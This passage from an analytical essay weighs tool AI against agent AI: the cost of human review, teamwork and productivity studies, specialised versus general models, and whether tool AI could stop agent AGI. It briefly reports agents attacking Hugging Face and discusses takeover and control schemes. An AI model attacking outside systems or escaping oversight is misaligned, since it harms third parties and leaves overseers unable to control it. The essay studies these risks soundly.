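Better AI makes fewer mistakes, which lowers *q*. If review prevented a serious error in only 0.2% of cases, the error would have to cost $198,000 for review to be worthwhile. But people also give better systems bigger jobs, which raises *L*, so review doesn't necessarily become less worthwhile as AI improves.

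A company can also review only some results. If software could pick out the riskiest tenth of the tasks for a person to review and check the rest itself, the average task in the example would take about 0.8 hours. That would recover most of the agent's advantage, but the system would be hard to call a tool, since nine in ten results would take effect without human review.

Some work happens too fast for people to review. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because no firm in that business can make a profit with many people in the loop. Nobody could have checked each order, so people could only have protected the firm by setting limits in advance and having a quick way to switch the software off.

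### Does the ability to act make a system more intelligent?

The argument about intelligence is mainly that a program gets more information from tests it chooses. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it only receives results from random temperatures, it needs about a thousand to find the answer to the nearest degree. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500, learn which half contains the answer, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

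For some skills the difference is even larger. Gwern points out that a recording of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a program that only studied the recording would have almost nothing to learn from. A robot that can try its best guess and adjust will make progress. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

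However, Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include the attention mechanism in translation programs as well as choices about how long to compute and which examples to train on. By Karnofsky's test, a program that does all of this and then prints a translation is still a tool. Developers can also train a system as an agent and release it only as an adviser, just as chess players use self-taught programs to analyse their games. Many of these examples therefore show that tools benefit from agent-like parts or training, but not that the finished system has to act for itself.

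The argument is stronger when the information can only come from acting in the world. A tool can propose an experiment for a chemist to run, but if the chemist takes a day and a robot would take an hour, an agent with a robot will learn much faster. This advantage nearly disappears when the experiment itself is slow, as in a two-year clinical trial, where starting an hour sooner makes almost no difference.

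### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves as a tool. Let *T* be the set of all the ways a tool can behave and *A* the larger set available to an agent. Then for any measure of value *V*,

max over *A* of *V* ≥ max over *T* of *V*

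because the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller set inside it.

The mathematics is right, but it applies to the best possible agent, and developers may build a much worse one. Gwern's conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time ahead of it for exploration to pay off. He also concedes that agents can be harder to build and take more computing to train. AutoGPT shows how the conditions can fail, because it did worse than GPT-4 alone on some GAIA questions even though it could have answered them directly.

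The proof also assumes that the agent pursues what its user values. If its goal is slightly wrong, its extra options give it more ways to do harm, while a tool's narrower range limits the damage. People may also give an agent less access because they trust it less. A hospital might let a program read patients' records because the program can't change prescriptions, and refuse the same access to an agent that could change them but chooses not to. The agent would then have less data than the tool, so *T* would no longer lie inside *A*.

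Most importantly, the proof compares two machines working alone, but a tool is used by a person who can also act. An agent outperforms the person and tool together only if the person hinders more than they help, and people have been testing this since the 1990s.

### Advanced chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov also described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who understood chess better and rivals with more powerful machines. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions.

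According to Gwern, people did not stay useful for much longer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used programs to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the work to the program and picked from its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes a slip of the mouse. People now mostly prepare opening moves in advance. Gwern gives no tournament results to support the 2007 date, so it is only approximate.

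Even on this account, people could still help chess programs for about a decade after a machine first beat the world champion. Chess suits machines unusually well because it has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, so people might remain useful for longer in messier work. But chess programs improved gradually over decades, and if general AI improves faster, people might stop being useful sooner.

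### Experiments on teamwork

Adding a person to a strong AI often makes the result worse in other fields too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, mostly on older AI that did not generate text or images. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

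Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and found similar results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The earlier estimate of this shortfall was 0.23, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference may be due to chance.

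A person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its user 80%. If the user can't tell when the AI is wrong and replaces a random fifth of its answers with their own, the pair is right 88% of the time. The user helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the job. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their analysis can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. If it did, people would do better to keep the parts they are good at than to check every decision the AI makes. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Experiments like these also usually compare average performance,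 so they are poor evidence about rare and very damaging errors, which are the main reason to keep a reviewer.

### Supervising AI in software companies

Programmers have used AI at work more than almost anyone, and at first it did not obviously help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss usually decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

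METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. Both figures probably underestimate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the first trial gives reason to doubt such self-reports.

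*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Across the records of 802 developers, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold by April 2026. The paper's main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold rise to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone, and some of its stricter methods gave much smaller figures. For the question of whether people using tools can keep up, the exact speed-up matters less than what happened to human review.

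The company had set out to give people a faster tool. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Within a year, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were just an approval, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

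Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though they could not measure serious incidents or how hard the new code will be to maintain. The inequality above implies that either many of the old reviews weren't worth doing or the losses haven't appeared yet.

AI reviewers cannot yet fully replace human ones, at least in science. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so they added something useful. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. AI reviewers' points also overlapped more, by about 21% compared with 3% among people. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to miss many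 of the errors that the first missed.

Steps done by people also limit how much software gets finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Together, AI tools of all kinds raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The number of new apps in app stores rose, but total use of new apps did not.

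Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage illustrates the effect. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, with both starting at 1 and, as an invented assumption, counting equally:

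output = (0.5 *X*⁻³ + 0.5 *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much autonomy adds. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. Most of the gain therefore came from tools that developers were still watching, although unattended agents were the newest. The human bottleneck currently limits users of both agents and simpler tools, but it also gives companies a strong reason to automate the human stages next.

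### Work that agents can't finish alone

Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can write down a test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

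The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons as the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed direction. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

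An experienced supervisor might have fixed much of this with a few minutes of advice each day, but the experiment didn't test that. It covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the result could soon be out of date.

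OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a less demanding use of agents, in which the company's researchers give them well-defined jobs. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, though a large minority needed none. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and did not report how long the interventions took. If they took only minutes, they would barely slow the agents down and would fall far short of the step-by-step approval that a tool requires.

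### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the study of AI research agents, expect people to stay in control for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use fully because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They distinguish what a model can do in a test from what people can rely on it to do, and expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They argue that companies can keep control through audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, without a person approving every action, and that a growing share of human work may consist of this kind of oversight.

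Liability gives companies a reason to keep such control. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a refund, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Companies can lose far more when errors have physical consequences. The driverless-car company Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

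The usual reply is that competition gradually reduces this control. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow agents down or stop them in some places, but he thinks there will always be pressure to use them. In a mild example, the software company that He and colleagues studied had more changes than people could review, so it reviewed fewer of them. Armies should face stronger pressure because their enemies can't sue them. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

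Recent events at OpenAI support both sides. A serious error led the company to restrain its most dangerous agent, but most of the computing moved to other models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's hacking skills. The computing allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of what they lost went to other models.

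Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and power stations, where the law applies and customers can wait. Their argument is weaker inside AI laboratories, which can use their own agents without first persuading a customer or, in most cases, a regulator.

### Speed, checking and the cost of error

Whether people with tools can keep up therefore varies by task. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of work.

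| Task | Value of speed | Cost of checking | Cost of an error | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in fractions of a second | Very high | Prohibitive for each order | High | Agents, with limits that people set beforehand |
| Fixing a bug in well-tested software | Moderate | Low and mostly automatic | Usually low, because developers can reverse it | Agents |
| Designing a bridge | Low | Much lower than the cost of designing it | Very high | People with tools |
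| Choosing a research question | Moderate | High, and results take months | Months of wasted work | People, at least for now |

When mistakes could do great harm, human review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can find them. An engineer can recalculate the loads on a bridge, so reviewing the design is worthwhile. Reviewing a superhuman economic plan that nobody can check is nearly useless, even though a mistake could do enormous harm. People with tools do best on work that is slow, harmful to get wrong and much easier to check than to do.

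Much of the work of building AI is the opposite. Automatic tests can score a good deal of it, a failed experiment usually wastes only computing power, and a laboratory can lose its lead through delay. People are still better at choosing what to work on, but that takes a small part of the working day, so one person can direct several agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own. They would have struggled to do this if someone had to approve each step.

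## Where do specialised systems still beat general ones?

The people in these comparisons mostly used general language models, the same kind that powers the agents. They could also use specialised systems, some of which do one job far better than any general model. A person with the right one might outperform a general agent, unless the agent can use it as well.

### What favours each kind

Specialised systems do well where somebody has collected a lot of data of one kind. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over fifty years. Developers can also build knowledge of the subject into the design. AlphaFold and similar programs compare a protein with related proteins in other species, because parts that touch in the folded shape tend to change together as species evolve.

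Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested one such program, OpenDDE, on 334 proteins. They used the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when a prediction has the right overall shape. OpenDDE scored 0.94 with the related sequences and 0.44 without them, although its database may have included sequences that biologists found after the test proteins.

In board games, an exact simulator can replace data, as it did for AlphaZero. Specialised systems also tend to be small and therefore cheap to run. The neural network in one version of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, has 240 million parameters and runs on a home computer. By contrast, when *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared general models across ten games, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 28 cents a turn. At that rate, a 40-move game of chess would cost about $11.

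General models have the advantage when a task needs language or knowledge of several subjects. A program that predicts protein structures can't read a paper about a protein or explain its prediction. Developing a drug also involves choosing a disease, checking patents and planning a trial, and no protein program does any of these.

Skills that a general model learns in one subject can help in another. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, gave the general model Qwen3.5-9B extra training on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins. Its average score on ten tests in other areas, such as graph puzzles and chemistry, rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Similar training on made-up shapes added less than one point. But when the group trained the same model much more heavily on protein tasks for *Calpha*, its accuracy on a broad knowledge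 test fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

### Proteins and weather

The gap between specialised and general systems is widest for protein structure. In autumn 2026 Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to write out the position of every amino acid in 180 proteins, without using other software. The models' average TM-scores on the three test sets were between 0.15 and 0.22, barely better than the score of about 0.14 for a random chain. ESMFold, a specialised program then three years old, scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins. Writing out coordinates is an unusual way to use a chatbot, and the group tried only one prompt.

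*Calpha* joins the language model Qwen3.5-9B to specialised components and scored 0.81 on the larger set of 334 proteins. A system that connected similar components without a language model scored 0.82, so general reasoning has not yet improved the predictions.

Specialised programs have made rapid progress in protein design, although there is no equivalent test of unaided chatbots in this field. In *De Novo Design of Protein Structure and Function with RFdiffusion*, Watson and colleagues (2023) designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, and about 19% of those they tested did. Earlier methods had often needed thousands of candidates to find one that worked.

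In weather forecasting, specialised AI competes mainly with HRES, the European weather centre's physical simulation of the atmosphere. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes Huawei's Pangu-Weather as the first AI model to beat traditional forecasts on accuracy. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in 2023. In its developers' tests, GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

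These results have two limits. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that the research versions of both models start from a reconstruction of the weather that forecasters don't have in real time. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites a study that found physical simulations still forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models. This makes sense because a model that learns from past weather has few examples near the record and none beyond it.

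General models aren't yet serious competitors in weather forecasting. Xu et al. surveyed the field in August 2026 (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*) and found no language-model system that had beaten the specialised ones on the main weather targets. Language models are more useful for explaining a forecast. In *AFDBench* (2026), for example, specialised models supply the numbers and a language model writes the discussion that American forecasters publish with them.

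### Chess and mathematics

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each of several models play 32 games against chess engines, and estimated ratings on the scale of the website Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071, well below the typical grandmaster's 2,730. Leela's network reached 2,987 according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). On such a scale, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

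1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. The gap of 786 points means that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in every 93 games. And that is against the network alone, without the search through future moves that a full chess engine adds.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built Queen, a small language model that reads the internal signals of Leela's network and explains its moves in words. Queen reached a rating of 2,697. Novaknown reports that it falls to 514 without Leela, but that figure comes from an early version that the researchers trained separately without the engine. The same early version with Leela reached 1,782. Most of Queen's skill clearly comes from Leela, though nobody has tested the finished version without it.

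General models have improved at chess, and there are newer ones than these. Plomecka and colleagues rated Gemini 4 Carbon 197 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro across their ten games, but they included no chess engines, so Carbon's strength on the Lichess scale is unknown. If its lead in chess alone were also 197 points and the two scales matched, Carbon would be rated about 2,400, nearly 600 points below Leela's network. General models can never overtake specialised programs at checkers, another of the ten games, because researchers solved it in 2007 and a specialised program can play it perfectly.

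In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof in full. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning by trial and error, and it writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

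A year later, an advanced version of the general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. These general models solved more problems than the specialised systems had in 2024, with much less help. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and Google had given Gemini extra mathematical training.

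Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that arguments a language model writes in ordinary language are hard to verify, whereas Lean can check AlphaProof's output. But a general model can also learn to write Lean, and its developers can use the same checker to train it. AlphaProof itself began as a language model, unlike Leela and AlphaFold.

| Task and measure | Date of result | Specialised system | General system |
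|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of 180 proteins, TM-score | Autumn 2026 | ESMFold, 0.75–0.90 | Four chatbots, 0.15–0.22 |
| Global weather, forecast error | 2023; survey of August 2026 | GraphCast, better than HRES on about 90% of measures | None known to match specialised models |
| Chess, Lichess rating | October 2026 | Leela's network, 2,987 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2,201 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, points out of 42 | July 2024 and July 2025 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 | Gemini and an OpenAI model, 35 each |

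### The case of BloombergGPT

General models had overtaken a specialised one before, in finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) compares the two models on several tasks. In conversations that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% of the questions correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places. A far smaller model that only classified news headlines beat both at that task.

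*Fin-R1* (2025) describes a language model for finance with only 7 billion parameters that beat much larger general models on financial calculations. Its developers started from a general model, though, and used another, DeepSeek-R1, to produce its training examples. Specialising a good general model can therefore still improve its performance on a narrow task, but the developer may have to do it again when a better general model comes out.

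Chess provides stronger evidence for specialisation. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that an ordinary Llama language model trained on chess games reached an estimated rating of 2,630. This is far above the figures Bhaskar and colleagues report for general models, although their method was different.

BloombergGPT specialised in reading and reasoning about text, which general models get better at anyway. Protein coordinates, grids of air pressure and chess positions make up very little of a chatbot's training data. General models will therefore probably overtake specialised ones sooner in fields like law and finance than in fields whose data aren't mainly text.

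### Agents can use the tools too

Specialised systems give people no advantage over agents that can also use them. An agent can use almost any software that a person can, so better tools may strengthen both people and agents. Economists would call tools and agents complements, because each makes the other more valuable.

An agent with access to a chess engine doesn't need to be good at chess to choose a strong move, because it can play the engine's moves. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which general models could consult the chess engine Leela and receive its five best moves with an evaluation of each.

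Agents have also directed specialised tools in real research. *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a team of GPT-4o agents that designed small antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19, with general guidance from a human researcher. The agents chose a protein language model, an older design program called Rosetta and a version of AlphaFold, which predicted structures that GPT-4o could not have predicted by itself. They wrote a procedure that combined the three tools. The team produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests found two that bound better to recent variants of the virus.

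*Augmenting Large Language Models with Chemistry Tools* (Bran et al., 2024) describes an agent that connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, including a synthesis planner and a robotic laboratory. The agent planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

Liu and colleagues note that when a language model uses a specialised predictor, the model's reasoning can affect the prediction only through the few inputs the predictor accepts. But this limit applies equally to a biologist who uses the same predictor.

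Faster tools can help agents more than people. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to set up each run of a program and read the result, and an agent needs 1 minute. If the program takes ten hours, the person gets a result every 620 minutes and the agent every 601, a difference of about 3%. If a new version takes one minute, the person needs 21 minutes and the agent 2, so the agent gets about ten times as many equally good results. This matters in a search through thousands of candidate drugs, but hardly matters to someone who needs a single forecast each morning.

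### When better tools would favour people

The owner of a tool can restrict access to it. When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit. The company later gave the parameters to academic researchers who applied for them. Such rules limit which people get a tool, but those people can usually let an agent run it. To favour people over agents, the owner would have to check that a person made each request, which would also slow down legitimate users.

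An agent without access to a tool might also write a substitute. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports on chess engines that coding agents wrote at people's request. The best reached a rating of about 2,100, and two of them beat a solid engine written by a person. The leading engines are rated above 3,500 on a similar scale, because they contain decades of knowledge and tuning. The people directing the agents stopped once progress levelled off and never asked for grandmaster strength, so the agents could perhaps have done better. Restricting access to a tool should therefore work best when the tool depends on data that an agent can't get.

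People can also have an advantage in physical work. Swanson's agents designed antibodies, but people made and tested them. An agent with no robot has to find someone willing to do the work, while a scientist may already have a laboratory and permission to use dangerous materials. This advantage shrinks as laboratories automate or sell their services online.

### How quickly do narrow tools become superhuman?

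Specialised systems advanced quickly once researchers had a suitable method. The first AlphaFold won an international contest in protein structure prediction in 2018, and two years later its successor predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments. The early AI weather models appeared in 2022, and by the end of 2023 AI models beat HRES on most measures. In 2017, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. AlphaProof is an exception because it earned a silver medal but never outperformed the best human contestants.

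Based on these cases, two or three years seems a reasonable estimate for a field that is ready. But all four are famous successes, and failures might look very different. The estimate also leaves out the preparation. AlphaFold used fifty years of experiments, and the weather models used about forty years of records. Chess programs had existed for nearly half a century before one beat the world champion.

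These fields had plenty of examples, a clear measure of success and rules that stayed the same, all of which strategy lacks. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. If a strategic decision takes a year to play out, someone following 1,000 at a time would need 44,000 years to see as many outcomes. A simulation would be faster, but it would have to predict how opponents respond, which is much of what the strategist is trying to learn.

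Forecasting world events is a partial test, because each question eventually has a definite answer. Xu et al. explain that even then, it is hard to tell from the outcome which step in the reasoning helped. Market prices give more frequent feedback, but they also reflect traders' mistakes. In one of the benchmarks they review, expert forecasters outperformed the models.

Research judgement has a similar problem, since it may take months to find out whether a question was a good one, and nobody sees what the rejected questions would have yielded. Persuasion is easier to train for, because a developer can ask people straight away whether they have changed their minds. But a persuasive system has to talk sensibly about almost anything, so it would probably be a general model, as would an adviser on strategy or research. A simple loop around such a model could turn it into an agent.

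## How capable must tool AI be to stop others from building agent AGI?

The more its owner has to do alone, the more capable a tool AI must be. A laboratory trying to stop every rival on its own would need AI far more capable than anything that exists. Governments that had already agreed not to build agent AGI could do much of the checking for compliance with inspectors and cameras, and AI would only make that work cheaper and less intrusive.

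People have proposed several ways to stop others from building agent AGI. The owner of a tool could gain a decisive military or technological advantage and forbid everyone else to continue. A government could use AI to watch anyone who might build an agent AGI. Countries could agree to limit AI and verify that the others comply. People sometimes add better defences and better products, which don't stop anyone from building an agent AGI, but defences reduce the harm that a hostile agent can do, and good tools may reduce the demand for agents.

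### Taking control with a tool

The simplest account is in Karnofsky and Tallinn, where the owner of GMAGI, Karnofsky's general tool, uses a short lead to develop superweapons and stop other people's AGI projects. Karnofsky thought even a greedy owner would keep GMAGI as a tool, and might let it improve its own prediction method, but only until it could display a fast and reliable plan for taking over.

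Tallinn asked what would happen if several groups had a GMAGI. He expected them to sabotage each other and to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a person, which would make the tools more like agents. Karnofsky agreed that groups would face this pressure but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous owner would probably have won by then.

This route requires the most capable AI. The tool has to invent something that can defeat nuclear-armed states, show how to make it before those states react, and predict what they will try. Tallinn's objection to narrow AI applies fully here, because enemies can attack the owner through whatever the tool is bad at. For example, a program that designs excellent missiles won't notice that a rival has bribed the factory's staff. Tallinn also warned that an owner could destroy the world by accident, by asking an ambiguous question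 and following the answer.

No AI system available in 2026 is close to capable enough to stop others from building agent AGI. AI systems can design proteins and find flaws in software much faster than people can, but somebody still has to make and test a weapon. That usually takes years, and the leading laboratories are only months ahead of their followers. A cyberattack is the most likely exception because it doesn't need a factory, though the victim could respond with ordinary weapons.

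Even an overwhelming weapon can't prevent anything if its owner won't use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. To stop others from building agent AGI, a national leader would have to threaten war over their computers, and the armed forces would have to obey. Tool AI can recommend this but can't give anyone the authority to do it.

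Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, described in 2018 how a state might gain such an advantage from narrow AI. He expected the work to happen inside an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, most likely the United States or China. The agency could combine fairly limited programs with secret data, a large budget and the country's existing weapons. He thought the advantage might last no more than a year.

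The agency would also have to know it was ahead, which is difficult when rivals bluff. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, two years before it tested one. Turchin therefore thought the advantage should begin with information. During the Second World War, British codebreakers had good reason to think they were ahead, because Germany kept using codes they had broken.

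Turchin did not recommend this plan. It amounts to starting a war against the rest of the world, and if the agency has overestimated its lead, it may cause a world war that it does not win.

### The AI Nanny and the AI police

If the plan worked, Turchin's state would set up an "AI police" to find unauthorised research worldwide. The nuclear strategy program used to win the war might be useless for this, since it can't recognise a hidden AI project.

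The AI police is a narrow version of an older idea, the AI nanny. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control over a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Its design would strongly discourage it from changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people could work out how to create that successor safely. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a nanny that held back superhuman AI for ever.

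Goertzel disliked the idea and compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. He reasoned that nobody could halt technology, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and that people would become less able to keep watch without help. He thought a couple of decades of concentrated effort might be enough to build the AI nanny.

The AI Nanny is an agent AGI, not a tool, and is meant to stop other people from building agent AGI, so somebody would first have to make an agent AGI safe. Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, the same problems the nanny was supposed to give people time to solve.

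Goertzel argued that building an AI that barely changes is much easier than preserving an AI's goals while it redesigns itself. That is a fair point, but limiting self-modification doesn't make the goals any easier to write. He wanted the nanny to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, which requires a very good understanding of what people want. He admitted that nobody could specify the goals perfectly. As a safeguard, he proposed making the nanny open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood them, though he accepted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

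Turchin's version avoids much of this difficulty by leaving people in charge. Narrow programs would search for suspicious activity, and officials would decide how to respond. Parts of the technology existed when he wrote. A Chinese company held data on hundreds of millions of faces, and police in New Orleans had used software from the American company Palantir to identify likely offenders by their social connections.

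Finding AGI projects is harder. Face recognition looks for a known person, and predictive policing learns from thousands of past crimes. Nobody has ever built an agent AGI in secret, so there are no examples to learn from, and much of the work would look like ordinary programming. A program that could distinguish AGI work from ordinary programming would have to understand code, research papers and conversations, so it would probably be a general language model, and Turchin's narrow AI police might need one.

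Only a government can legally search offices and seize computers, and normally only within its own borders. Goertzel accepted that his AI nanny would require either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party that imposed it without permission.

Whoever ran such a system could also use it against political opponents. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that he worried more about a person using GMAGI to gain control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a harmful program. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check their power. Turchin feared that corrupt officials would use the system for their own profit, and that an overcentralised police force might fail to watch its own centre, where somebody could build the forbidden AI.

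### Can a safe system be strong enough?

Let *P* be the capability a machine needs to prevent others from building AGI, and *S* the highest capability at which people can still use a machine safely. Any plan to stop AGI with a single powerful machine can work only if *P* is less than *S*.

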